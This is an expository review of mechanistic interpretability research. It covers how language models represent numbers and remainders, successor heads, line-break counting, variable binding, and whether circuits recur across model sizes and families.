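Periods of 2, 5 and 10 appear in many models, but this doesn't show that they all add in this way. Fu and colleagues, who include all four researchers from the GPT-2 XL study, found strong waves with these periods in the number embeddings of every language system they examined, including older word embeddings that were never meant to do arithmetic. The same periods appear even in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text.

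A more demanding test is whether a linear classifier can predict a number's remainder from its embedding. Fu and colleagues trained several types of model, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, classifiers for remainders modulo 10 scored 85 with a transformer's embeddings and 78 with those of a newer type of recurrent network, which processes text one token at a time. With an older type, the LSTM, the classifier scored no better than chance, even though the LSTM had stronger waves of period 10 than the transformer. The score improved when the researchers gave the LSTM residual connections like a transformer's.

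They then changed the transformer's training text to see where the useful structure comes from.

| Change to the training text | Score for remainders modulo 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| Texts split into pieces of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most one number in each text | 45.0 |
| Numbers in each text exchanged for those of another text | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random, with the same overall frequencies | about 0 |

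The waves remained after every change, including the last, which removes all connection between a number and its surroundings. They can therefore come from how often each number occurs, whereas readable remainders also require information about nearby words and numbers. As with the small networks, interventions such as the filtering and patching experiments are needed to show that a model uses its waves.

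Training on addition can also produce readable remainders, depending on how the tokenizer splits numbers. Fu and colleagues trained models on sums of up to nine digits, with three digits in each token. Each token of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a possible carry, so the task includes modular addition. These models represented remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every number fitted into one token, the models mostly scored near chance, and their waves differed between training runs.

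The periods also depend on the number system. Models that learned addition in base 15 represented remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. Those that learned it in base 16 had waves at arbitrary frequencies and no readable remainders. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to 10 and 15 being products of two different primes, which lets a network split the task into two smaller ones, while 16 is a power of 2.

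### Errors in multiplication

A model that represents a number's parity separately from its exact value could get a digit wrong and still get its parity right. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, found this pattern in multiplication. They gave five small models 16,991 problems, ranging from one-digit numbers to three-digit by four-digit numbers. A wrong digit chosen at random has the right parity about 44 per cent of the time, because four of the nine wrong digits share the right digit's parity.

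| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were also off by only 1.1 per cent on average. This fits a model that estimates size well and has a reliable signal for parity but loses the exact digit. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, most wrong digits were instead off by one, though only the largest problems have digits there.

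The pattern of errors in multiplication differs from what researchers had found for addition. Bolton and colleagues cite a study of ten-digit sums in which errors were often off by one and occurred mainly where a small disturbance could create or remove a carry. When they applied that explanation to two-digit multiplication in Qwen3.5-2B, it predicted error rates less accurately than assuming a constant rate. Multiplication requires several partial products, and its carries can be much larger than 1.

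It is unclear why only the Qwen models show the effect. Qwen and Gemma both split numbers into single digits, but Gemma shows no effect. Llama uses one token for up to three digits, and putting spaces between the digits did not produce the effect. Llama and Gemma got so few problems right that their wrong digits may be close to guesses. Bolton and colleagues examined only the answers, so they can't tell whether Qwen3.5-2B has a separate circuit for parity. They suggest looking for one by patching activations between problems whose answers differ in parity.

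## Successor heads, character counting and variable binding

A single attention head can move one step forward in a sequence, turning "Monday" into "Tuesday", "3" into "4" and "January" into "February". This is a much simpler mechanism than the one Llama-3.1-8B uses for month arithmetic. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found such heads in several families of language models.

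### One step forward in a sequence

Unlike an induction head, a successor head can write a token that has not yet occurred in the text, because it follows an order the model learned in training. The OV circuit does this work. To isolate it, Gould and colleagues passed single tokens through the embedding, the first MLP layer, the head's OV matrix and the unembedding, and left out the rest of the model:

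logits = W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E t)

Here t is the input token. The tokens tested were the numbers from 1 to 200, number words, ordinals such as "first", the letters of the alphabet, and weekdays and months in full and abbreviated form. A head succeeds on a token if it gives the next item a higher logit than any other item in the same sequence. A successor head must succeed on more than half of the tokens.

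Successor heads occur in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. GPT-2 Large is an exception, as none of its heads passes the test. In Pythia-1.4B, which Gould and colleagues studied most closely, the best head succeeded eight times as often as the next best.

One matrix can handle both months and numbers because the model stores an item's place in its sequence largely separately from the sequence it belongs to. The vector for "February" is roughly a "second item" vector plus a "month" vector. Gould and colleagues trained two linear maps to separate these parts, then combined the place from one token with the sequence from another. This gave the right token for every held-out pair. It also worked for most Roman numerals, which were not used to train the maps. For example, combining the place of "VII" with the sequence of "January" gave "July". But I, V and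 X came out as 9, 22 and 24, their places in the alphabet. When the combined vectors were fed to the successor head, it gave the right next item for 90 per cent of the held-out pairs but only 12.5 per cent of the Roman numerals, so the maps don't capture exactly what the head uses.

Gould and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder and found that the most important feature for predicting the next number usually depended on the current number's last digit, so 3, 23 and 93 tended to share one. They call these ten features, f₀ to f₉, the mod-10 features. The feature f₂ is also present in "February", "second" and "twelve". A linear classifier trained only on numerals gave the right remainder mod 10 for 94 of 102 other tokens. The same pattern of features appeared in Pythia-2.8B and a version of GPT-2 medium.

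If the head really uses these features, exchanging one for another should change its output. For example,

"fifth" − k f₅ + k f₇

should act like "seventh", where k depends on how strongly f₅ is present. Given this vector, the head does favour "eighth". When the new remainder was larger than the old one, such changes worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers from 20 to 29 and in 53 per cent for months. Changes in the other direction mostly failed, because the head favours later items over earlier ones, and the mod-10 features don't account for this bias. In two thirds of the downward changes to numbers in the twenties, the answer was ten too high. Changes to weekdays and letters didn't work at all. Months cause trouble because the first and eleventh have the same remainder, and f₁ acts like "November" rather than "January".

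These experiments show what the head would write, but not what the whole model would predict. To see when the head matters on ordinary text, Gould and colleagues replaced its direct contribution to the output of Pythia-1.4B with an average. About 38 per cent of the head's benefit came from tokens that continued a sequence. It also helped complete acronyms and predict items later than the immediate successor. In all 64 numbered lists they tested, it made a larger direct contribution to the right answer than any other head. They take this as evidence that the head is necessary for such lists, but it doesn't show that the model would fail without the head.

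The recurrence of successor heads shows that one short path through the weights can have the same function in language models of very different sizes. It isn't evidence about toy models, because even the smallest model with a successor head is a language model trained on ordinary text.

The orders of the weekdays and the alphabet are human conventions. Anyone could check that the head maps each item to the next if they had lists of token numbers in the right order, but someone who knows the sequences has to supply those lists. Remainders are defined purely mathematically, though a preference for remainders modulo 10 probably reflects the decimal system.

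### Counting characters to the end of a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a model has to start a new line when the next word won't fit. It receives only token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published by Anthropic in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem. They wrapped prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model was predicting most line breaks correctly.

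In the main example, the line width is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which with its space would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model predicts a line break. In a matching prompt the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46, and the model writes it. The prediction therefore depends on the length of the current line, the width of earlier lines and the length of a word the model has not yet written.

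Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the length of the current line in characters. For the first few tokens of a line, each of these heads attends to the preceding line break. Later, its attention spreads over recent tokens. This attention pattern indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains, and the head's OV circuit converts that into characters at about four per token, adjusting for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

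To see how the model stores the character count, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a curve that twists through six dimensions, which contain 95 per cent of the variation between them. The researchers call this curve a manifold, a term that also covers surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts. Ten features each cover part of the curve, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and the parts get longer as the count rises. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would have to be extremely long to keep 150 counts apart, and a separate direction for each count, which would use up too much of the stream.

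The curve also lets the model compare the count with the line width. At each line break, the model uses a similar curve to represent the length of the line that just ended. "Boundary heads" use the current count as the query and this width as the key. In the residual stream, the vector for a count is most similar to the vector for the same width, but the cosine similarity is only about 0.25. A boundary head's QK matrix rotates the curves so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the line break when the current line is nearly full.

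A single circle shows the principle in simplified form. If a count i is at angle θi and a width w is at angle θw, turning the count through a further θδ gives the attention score

cos(θ(i + δ − w))

which is highest when exactly δ characters remain. With δ = 5, a count of 45 in a 50-character line gets the same score as a count of 75 in an 80-character line. On a straight line the score would be proportional to i × w. This grows whenever either number does, so it has no peak to mark the end of the line.

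The model combines several boundary heads with different offsets. One head alone gives similar outputs when 5 or 17 characters remain, but the sum of three heads separates these cases. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from averages and used it to predict line breaks in real text. It scored 0.91, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

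They tested the account with several interventions:

- Removing the count's six-dimensional subspace greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect on other tokens.
- In the "aluminum" prompt, they replaced the vector for the true count with the average vector for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line, and changing only the six dimensions was enough.
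- Removing or replacing the estimate of the characters remaining had similar effects.

The substitutions show that the model uses the count and the remaining distance when it decides. The evidence for the rotation itself comes mainly from the weights and attention patterns.

Knowing which heads count characters also let Gurnee and colleagues find a way to mislead the model. In files that record changes to code, "@@" can mark a new place to count from, and some of these heads attend to it instead of the preceding line break. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, without changing the length of the line, drew the attention of these heads and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive were largely strings common in code, and they also tended to distract the counting heads most.

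There is little evidence about this mechanism in small models. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which predicting line breaks was one of the main skills of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, but that finding doesn't show which circuit produces the ability. The small networks that learned modular addition also compare numbers by angle, though on closed circles with several frequencies. Even in Claude 3.5 Haiku, it is unclear how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines or handles words of more than one token.

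Checking the counting steps requires token positions and a table of each token's character count, but not the meaning of any word. Although predicting that the next word is "aluminum" depends on meaning, the line-break circuit takes that prediction as an input and uses only the word's length.

### Keeping values with their names

Suppose a text states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say where Bob lives, a model has to keep Bob together with Thailand. Its weights can't supply the link, because another text may pair the names differently. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) propose that models add a matching tag, or binding ID, to both members of each pair. If the name e and the country a form pair number k, the vectors at their positions are

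name: f_E(e) + b_E(k)

country: f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The first term in each line represents the word, and the second is a tag for the pair it belongs to. The tag doesn't depend on which name or country it accompanies. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country with the same tag as Bob.

If so, exchanging the countries' tags should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 texts, then added it at one country's position and subtracted it at the other's. The table gives LLaMA-30b's accuracy, measured against the original text.

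| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of tags reversed the answers, and swapping both restored them. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Feng and Steinhardt also altered the position information as if the two names, or the two countries, had changed places. The answers hardly changed, so the model was not simply selecting the nearest country.

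The tags work across tasks. With three pairs, tags taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88 per cent for the capitals task's own tags and 33 per cent for chance. The exchanges worked better in larger Pythia and LLaMA models than in smaller ones. However, Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model binds entities differently.

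Tags that record only the order of the pairs may not be enough for longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that, in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, retrieval by order works well near the beginning and end of a list but becomes unreliable in the middle. The models supplement it with a "lexical" mechanism, which finds an item through the word it is paired with, and a "reflexive" one, which points directly to the item.

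Researchers can use small transformers to study how a model learns to bind values to names. For *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer model with 37.8 million parameters on 17-line programs. If a program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, for example, the model has to find the value of z by following the chain back to 8 and ignoring other assignments. Chains have up to four steps.

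The model learned in three stages. At first it learned only to answer with a digit, and it was right 12 per cent of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent because the model learned to answer with a number from the first or second line, where the long chains often began. In the last stage it learned to follow the chains, and accuracy rose above 99.9 per cent.

To trace the final mechanism, Wu and colleagues patched in values from runs with a different number at the start of the chain. The number moves from one assignment to the next, mainly in layers 6 to 9, and reaches the end of the program in layer 11. One head, 8.3, takes part in both the second and the third step, so the steps don't use entirely separate sets of heads. The model also keeps its old shortcut, often sending the answer straight to the end in the second layer when it is on the first line. The chain-following heads override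 this shortcut when it would give the wrong number. The tracing is less complete for four-step chains, where patching single positions loses the signal after the second assignment.

Wu and colleagues also found that separate parts of the residual stream encode values and names. At the position of an assigned value, ten directions encode the number and 26 encode the variable it belongs to. Swapping only the ten number directions had the predicted effect in 92 per cent of tests, and swapping only the 26 variable directions did in 87 per cent.

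A model can also look up a value and use it in a calculation. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer on problems such as b = 17, 14 + b = ?, with sums modulo 59. It solves them in three steps:

1. In the first layer, the position of 17 receives the name b from the token before it, and the equals sign at the end receives the names or numbers to add.
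2. In the second layer, the equals sign matches its b with the b stored beside 17, and fetches 17. It fetches 14 directly.
3. The MLP layer adds the two numbers using Fourier features, as the networks trained only on modular addition do.

The first two steps are almost the same as in an induction circuit. An ordinary induction head would then predict 17, but this head passes the number to the MLP layer. The model learned to add plain numbers first, within about 5,000 training steps. Its ability to look up variables improved abruptly soon afterwards, and it used the existing addition circuit to add the values it fetched.

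This reuse helps the model with new combinations. Exoo and colleagues left about 30 per cent of all pairs of numbers out of training, whether written directly or as variables, and the model correctly answered 99.4 per cent of a test set of such pairs. It also answered 99.6 per cent correctly when variables appeared in places in the sum where they had never appeared during training. Just before the MLP layer, the model's internal state was nearly the same whether the numbers came from variables or stood in the sum. The second layer's OV circuit and the MLP layer, run on their own, added 99.94 per cent of all pairs correctly. Exoo and colleagues rely mainly on the weights and on these comparisons, mostly from a single training run, so their causal evidence is weaker than that from the swaps in the other two studies.

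Both small models store a variable's name at the position of its value. Binding IDs in pretrained models also allow a value to be looked up by matching, but they don't depend on the variable's name, so a large model isn't simply running a larger version of the same circuit. The lexical mechanism in *Mixing Mechanisms* is closer to what the small models do. None of these experiments shows that a pretrained model passes the values it looks up to a shared addition circuit, as the model of Exoo and colleagues does.

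Anyone could check the two small models using only token numbers, by replacing every variable with an arbitrary symbol. Checking the pretrained models requires someone who understands the sentences to match the names with their values, and the answer "Bangkok" requires knowing the capital of Thailand. The tags contain no information about people or countries, which is why tags from a task about shapes still work.

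## Whether small and large models share the same circuits

Small models that look up variables and pretrained models that track which country goes with which person both retrieve a value by matching, but they match different things. Whether they share a circuit depends on what "sharing a circuit" means. It could mean that two models follow the same algorithm, such as finding the repeated name and copying the other one, that they use the same kinds of component, such as duplicate-token heads and name movers, or, most strictly, that they have the same weights.

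Even two training runs of one architecture rarely produce the same weights. Swapping two neurons in an MLP layer, along with all their connections, changes the weight matrices but not the function the network computes. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! equivalent arrangements, and random starting weights lead each run to a different one. Models of different sizes don't have matrices of the same shape. So the useful questions are how far algorithms and kinds of component recur across models, and whether a list of heads or neurons is good evidence about either.

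### The Pythia models during training

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked four simple tasks as the Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens. The tasks were choosing the right name, matching a verb to its subject, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. They used EAP-IG, which estimates from gradients how much each connection matters.

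The same kinds of head appeared at similar points in training. Most models developed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens. Name movers appeared in most models between 2 and 8 billion tokens, at or just before the point where performance on the name task rose. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks sooner. On the name task, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion.

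Individual heads kept changing roles during training, while performance stayed steady. In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, 5.9, lost its successor behaviour near the end of training, just as head 11.0 gained more of it.

Tigges and colleagues used path patching on three steps of the name task to test whether the algorithm changed when the heads did. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the expected kind of head by the effect of ablating every component that could have contributed. This share was above 70 per cent for the heads that write the answer and generally above 50 per cent for the earlier steps. The share did not shift sharply when heads changed roles, and it was also high in the larger models.

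This is good evidence that the general algorithm stays the same even when the particular heads change, at least within one model family. But a share of 50 per cent means that half of the effect comes from parts the description leaves out, and the components differed somewhat. Pythia-160m did the task without duplicate-token heads, while larger models used them. Copy-suppression heads helped the Pythia models by lowering the wrong name's score, whereas in GPT-2 small they lower the right name's score. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

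### Comparing subspaces instead of heads

If heads can change while the algorithm stays, a comparison between models needs something more stable than heads. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for a subspace, a small set of directions in a model's activations, that carries what a task needs. The paper is a preprint by a single author. Its method, algorithmic core extraction, has four steps:

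1. Record the activations at one layer for many inputs, subtract their mean, and stack them as the rows of a matrix H.
2. For each input, calculate how much the relevant outputs would change if each activation changed slightly. Stack these sensitivities in a matrix J.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ, which ranks patterns by how strongly the activations vary in directions that affect the output.
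4. Keep the first r columns of U, written U_r. The core is the space spanned by the columns of HᵀU_r.

If two directions vary independently, core extraction selects one that varies slightly but determines the answer over one that varies a great deal but has no effect on the output. A method that measures only variation would do the opposite. Schiffman then tests the core with ablations. The core is sufficient if the model can still do the task when only the core remains, and necessary if removing it reduces performance to about chance.

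The simplest test used a Markov chain with four states in a ring. At each step, the chain stays where it is with probability 0.75 or moves to the next state with probability 0.25. Three one-layer transformers, trained from different random starts, predicted the next state with 74.8 per cent accuracy, close to the best possible 75 per cent. In each model, a core of three of the 64 dimensions was enough to keep that accuracy, and removing the core reduced it to between 24 and 26 per cent.

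The cores of different models were nearly perpendicular, as unrelated directions in 64 dimensions usually are. But after a linear change of coordinates, the positions of the same inputs in two cores matched closely, with correlations of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.93 to 0.96. The third correlation best distinguishes the cores from random subspaces, which had correlations of 0.89, 0.65 and 0.16.

Schiffman also fitted a matrix that predicts the next position in the core from the current one. Its eigenvalues should match those of the chain, which are

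0.75 + 0.25ω, for ω = 1, i, −1, −i

Besides the eigenvalue 1, which every Markov chain has, the chain's transition matrix has eigenvalues 0.75 ± 0.25i and 0.5. The fitted matrices had the same complex pair and a third value between 0.48 and 0.51. Any three coordinates that record only the current state would give these eigenvalues, because the chain generated the sequences used for the fit. The match therefore shows only what information the cores hold. The ablations show that the models depend on that information.

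### How redundancy changes a circuit

Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53 and fitted a matrix to describe how the core changes when the answer increases by 1. When the networks began to generalize, the matrix's eigenvalues moved onto the unit circle, so it had become a set of rotations. This is consistent with the clock algorithm but doesn't rule out the pizza algorithm, which also represents the answer as an angle. The number of frequencies and their values differed between runs.

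The number of frequencies also grew after the networks had learned the task. With continued weight decay, the core expanded from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the networks eventually used nearly all 26 available frequencies. When Schiffman turned off weight decay after generalization, the cores stayed small. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed, but many more had to be removed to make the network fail.

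The penalty on large weights leads to a larger circuit because it depends on the squares of the weights. Suppose the right answer needs a total lead of 1 and every frequency contributes equally. One frequency of strength 1 incurs a penalty of 1² = 1. Two of strength 0.5 incur 0.25 each, or 0.5 in total, and 26 of strength 1/26 incur about 0.04 in total. The penalty is therefore smallest when the circuit uses every available frequency.

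The same reasoning predicts that a larger modulus p, which offers more frequencies, shortens the delay between memorizing and generalizing:

delay = −Ω ln(1 − p_crit / p)

With the fitted values Ω ≈ 3,800 training steps and p_crit ≈ 21, the formula gives a delay of about 4,300 steps for p = 31 and 890 for p = 101. It fitted the observed delays closely, and networks with p = 17 or less did not generalize within 50,000 steps. A larger modulus also provides more training examples, but when Schiffman enlarged the training set at p = 31 by adding separate copies of the task or alternative names for the numbers, the delay stayed about the same.

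Two networks can therefore use the same algorithm and still have circuits of very different sizes, simply because one of them trained for longer.

### Two linked subspaces in six language models

Schiffman then applied the method to GPT-2 small, medium and large, Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (9 billion) and Qwen2.5 (32 billion). A single direction in each model was enough for subject-verb agreement. Reversing it in GPT-2 medium during text generation produced "all men is created equal". The positions of prompts along this direction correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. But the direction lies in the last few layers of every model, so it shows that the models represent the result similarly, not that they find the subject in the same way.

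Choosing the right name is a better test because it takes several steps. A core at the final token alone could reverse the answer, but removing it left the behaviour largely intact. Schiffman therefore extracted two cores, one at the second mention of the repeated name and one at the final token. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads carry information between these two positions. Together the cores had between 16 and 143 dimensions. The table gives the results on new sentences with new names, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means the model always prefers the wrong name.

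| Change to the model | Score across the six models |
|---|---|
| Keep only the two cores at these positions | above 0.99 |
| Reverse either core alone | below 0.07 |
| Remove both cores | 0.53 to 0.69 |

Schiffman fitted a linear map from the first core to the second on unmodified runs. When Schiffman swapped the contents of the first core, the map predicted 61 to 87 per cent of the resulting change in the second. Schiffman also aligned the activations of two models and used one model's map to predict the other's response. This map explained 60 per cent of the change on average, compared with 77 per cent for the other model's own map and none when the alignment was shuffled.

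If these results hold up, they are the best evidence so far that models from different families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, share an intermediate step of this task. They don't show that the models share heads, or even kinds of head. Two models could have the same relation between the cores but use different computations between those cores. The test is also narrow, because the two prompts in each pair differ only in which name occurs twice. Schiffman acknowledges that showing a subspace to be necessary, sufficient and controllable doesn't fully describe a mechanism.

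### Why overlap between circuits can mislead

Researchers often compare circuits by counting shared parts, but overlap can suggest a common mechanism where there is none. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers recurred across prompts but were hardly specific to their tasks. Neuron circuits seldom recurred, but they were task-specific. On average, removing a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than removing another task's. On the name task, however, removing the task's own neuron circuit did not change accuracy.

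In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, which ranged from addition to science questions. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text. These components probably do work that every task needs. Li and Subramani also removed only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. This usually harmed the other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit contained them. For addition, however, it cut accuracy by 95 per cent on addition itself and by 25 per cent on the other tasks.

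The result also depends on the search method. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which uses a different rule to trace an output back through the layers. They measured overlap as the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. So the measured overlap between a small and a large model's circuits may depend more on the method than on the models, especially if the researchers used a different method for each.

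Circuits can also overlap little when their mechanism is the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 copying circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of them, and ran each extraction three times with new samples.

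| Model | Overlap, same frequency band | Overlap, different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Repeating an extraction changed the list of connections nearly as much as changing the band did, and the lists varied more in larger models. These differences had little effect on copying. In Pythia-1.4b, adding the connections found for only one band to those common to all conditions raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others. In models above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

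Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections. To check that their tests could find a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and the tests detected the two mechanisms. However, they studied mainly one simple task, and their tests would have missed differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

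Their results also show that a circuit's measured accuracy can depend on how it is tested. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of any part that belongs to it, not just the connections the search selected. In Pythia-1.4b, this more lenient test raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 85 percentage points.

### Differences between model families

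The number of heads a task depends on can differ more between model families than between model sizes. Venkatesh compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, in which groups of heads share their keys and values. The table shows how many heads had to be removed, most important first, to cut performance by 80 per cent.

| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
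| Copying random tokens | 22 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Recalling facts | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh attributes the difference to the attention design, but acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method. The low numbers for Qwen may not mean that it has simpler circuits, because removing one shared set of keys and values disrupts several heads at once. In both Qwen models in the table, the critical head for names and for facts is also in the first layer, so it may supply something that all later layers need. That would be the same lack of specificity that Li and Subramani found.

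Models of similar size can also agree on what they represent and differ in where they represent it. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared two code models with about 7 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, on 58 constructs in Python and 57 in Rust. For each construct, such as a "for" loop, Wilam found the neurons that were active in every prompt containing it. Wilam then calculated what share of them were not consistently active when the keyword appeared elsewhere, such as in a comment. (Wilam calls these sets of neurons circuits, though they don't include connections.)

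The two models ranked the constructs similarly by this share, with correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But for both languages, the share peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. Some of the agreement may come from the languages themselves, since Wilam finds that the share depends on how ambiguous a keyword is. The difference in layers could be partly due to using one activation threshold for both models, whose activations may differ in size. This too is a single-author preprint, and a third model might not follow the same pattern.

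### What a toy model predicts about a large one

Circuits from toy models are most useful for predicting what kinds of steps to look for in larger models. Based on the two-layer induction circuit, we would expect larger transformers to have heads that copy what followed an earlier match, and we would expect these heads to use the output of previous-token heads in earlier layers. Both predictions held in the Pythia models that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied. Previous-token heads were over-represented in the part of the copying circuits common to all conditions, and heads with the induction attention pattern had weights more strongly linked to previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did.

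The toy circuit doesn't predict which layer a large model's induction heads will be in, how many there will be, or which connections a search will return. It also doesn't predict how much the large model relies on them, because a toy model lacks most of the other mechanisms that could perform the same function. In few-shot learning, for example, function-vector heads matter more relative to induction heads as models grow. Similarly, the addition networks suggest that large models may contain periodic representations of numbers, but they don't predict which periods will appear or whether the model will use these representations for modular arithmetic.

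Predictions about which algorithm a model uses are safest when few algorithms can solve the task. To copy an arbitrary token after a match, a model must somehow connect each token with the one before it, whichever heads it uses. Most tasks allow more variation, and even modular addition can be done with either the "clock" or the "pizza" algorithm.

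## Which steps can be found and described without human concepts

Someone who has only token numbers and positions can check the copying rule, but not a claim about legal language. Most known circuits fall between these extremes because they apply a simple operation to a variable that may take human knowledge to identify.

| Operation | Variable carried | Human knowledge needed to state it |
|---|---|---|
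| Match an earlier token and copy the next one (induction head) | Token identity | None |
| Suppress a predicted token that has already occurred (copy suppression) | Token identity | None |
| Match places in a pattern and copy from one of them (symbolic induction) | Position in the pattern | None |
| Match a tag and fetch the item that shares it (binding) | Pair number | None for the tag itself |
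| Rotate by two angles in turn (modular addition) | Number | Which token stands for which number |
| Rotate on several circles and estimate the size (ordinary addition) | Number | The same, plus decimal notation |
| Rotate a count and match it with a line width (line breaks) | Number of characters | The length of each token |
| Move one step along a sequence (successor head) | Position in a learned sequence | The order of weekdays, months and letters |
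| Detect a repeat, suppress it and copy the alternative (indirect objects) | Position and identity of the repeated name | Which tokens are names |
| Match a word and copy it or its translation (concept induction head) | Word meaning | Which words mean the same |
| Encode the relation that examples share (function-vector head) | Task | What the examples have in common |

Matching, copying, suppressing and rotating can be described using only sameness, order and arithmetic, so human knowledge is needed almost only to define the variable a step acts on. Sometimes a person can supply that knowledge as a list, such as the months in order or the length of each token. Names, meanings and tasks are harder to define because no short list covers every case.

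### Names, words and tasks

The duplicate-token heads in the name circuit can be described without the concept of a name, but the name movers are harder to describe without it because they copy "Mary" and not "store". One could instead list the tokens they copy, and anyone could check the list. But the list gives no reason to expect the heads to copy a token left off it, whereas a person told that they copy names would expect them to copy any other name.

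Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, replaced the names in the name task with "Person X" and "Person Y". GPT-2 small still chose the right letter 99.8 per cent of the time, so one rule, "copy the alternative that occurred once", describes both versions. The circuits were less general than this rule. The researchers compared seven pairs of versions of the task, and in GPT-2 small, at least one circuit in every pair worked noticeably worse on the other version than that version's own circuit did.

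Where concept induction heads attend can be described without human concepts, but saying that the words they link share a meaning requires them. A relation such as country and capital can at least be written as a list of token pairs. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes a way to look for such relations in a head's weights without running the model. Researchers can name a relation and measure how strongly each head implements it, as they did for 20 relations in six models. They can also start from a head and list its most prominent operations, which is how they found one that maps "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". The pairs come from the weights, but it takes human knowledge to see that each one leads to a longer unit of time.

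### Choosing what to look for

Finding a circuit is a separate problem from describing it. Researchers can find induction heads with random tokens, but to find the name circuit, Wang and colleagues had to choose the behaviour and write matched prompts, which required knowing which words are names and which sentences are comparable.

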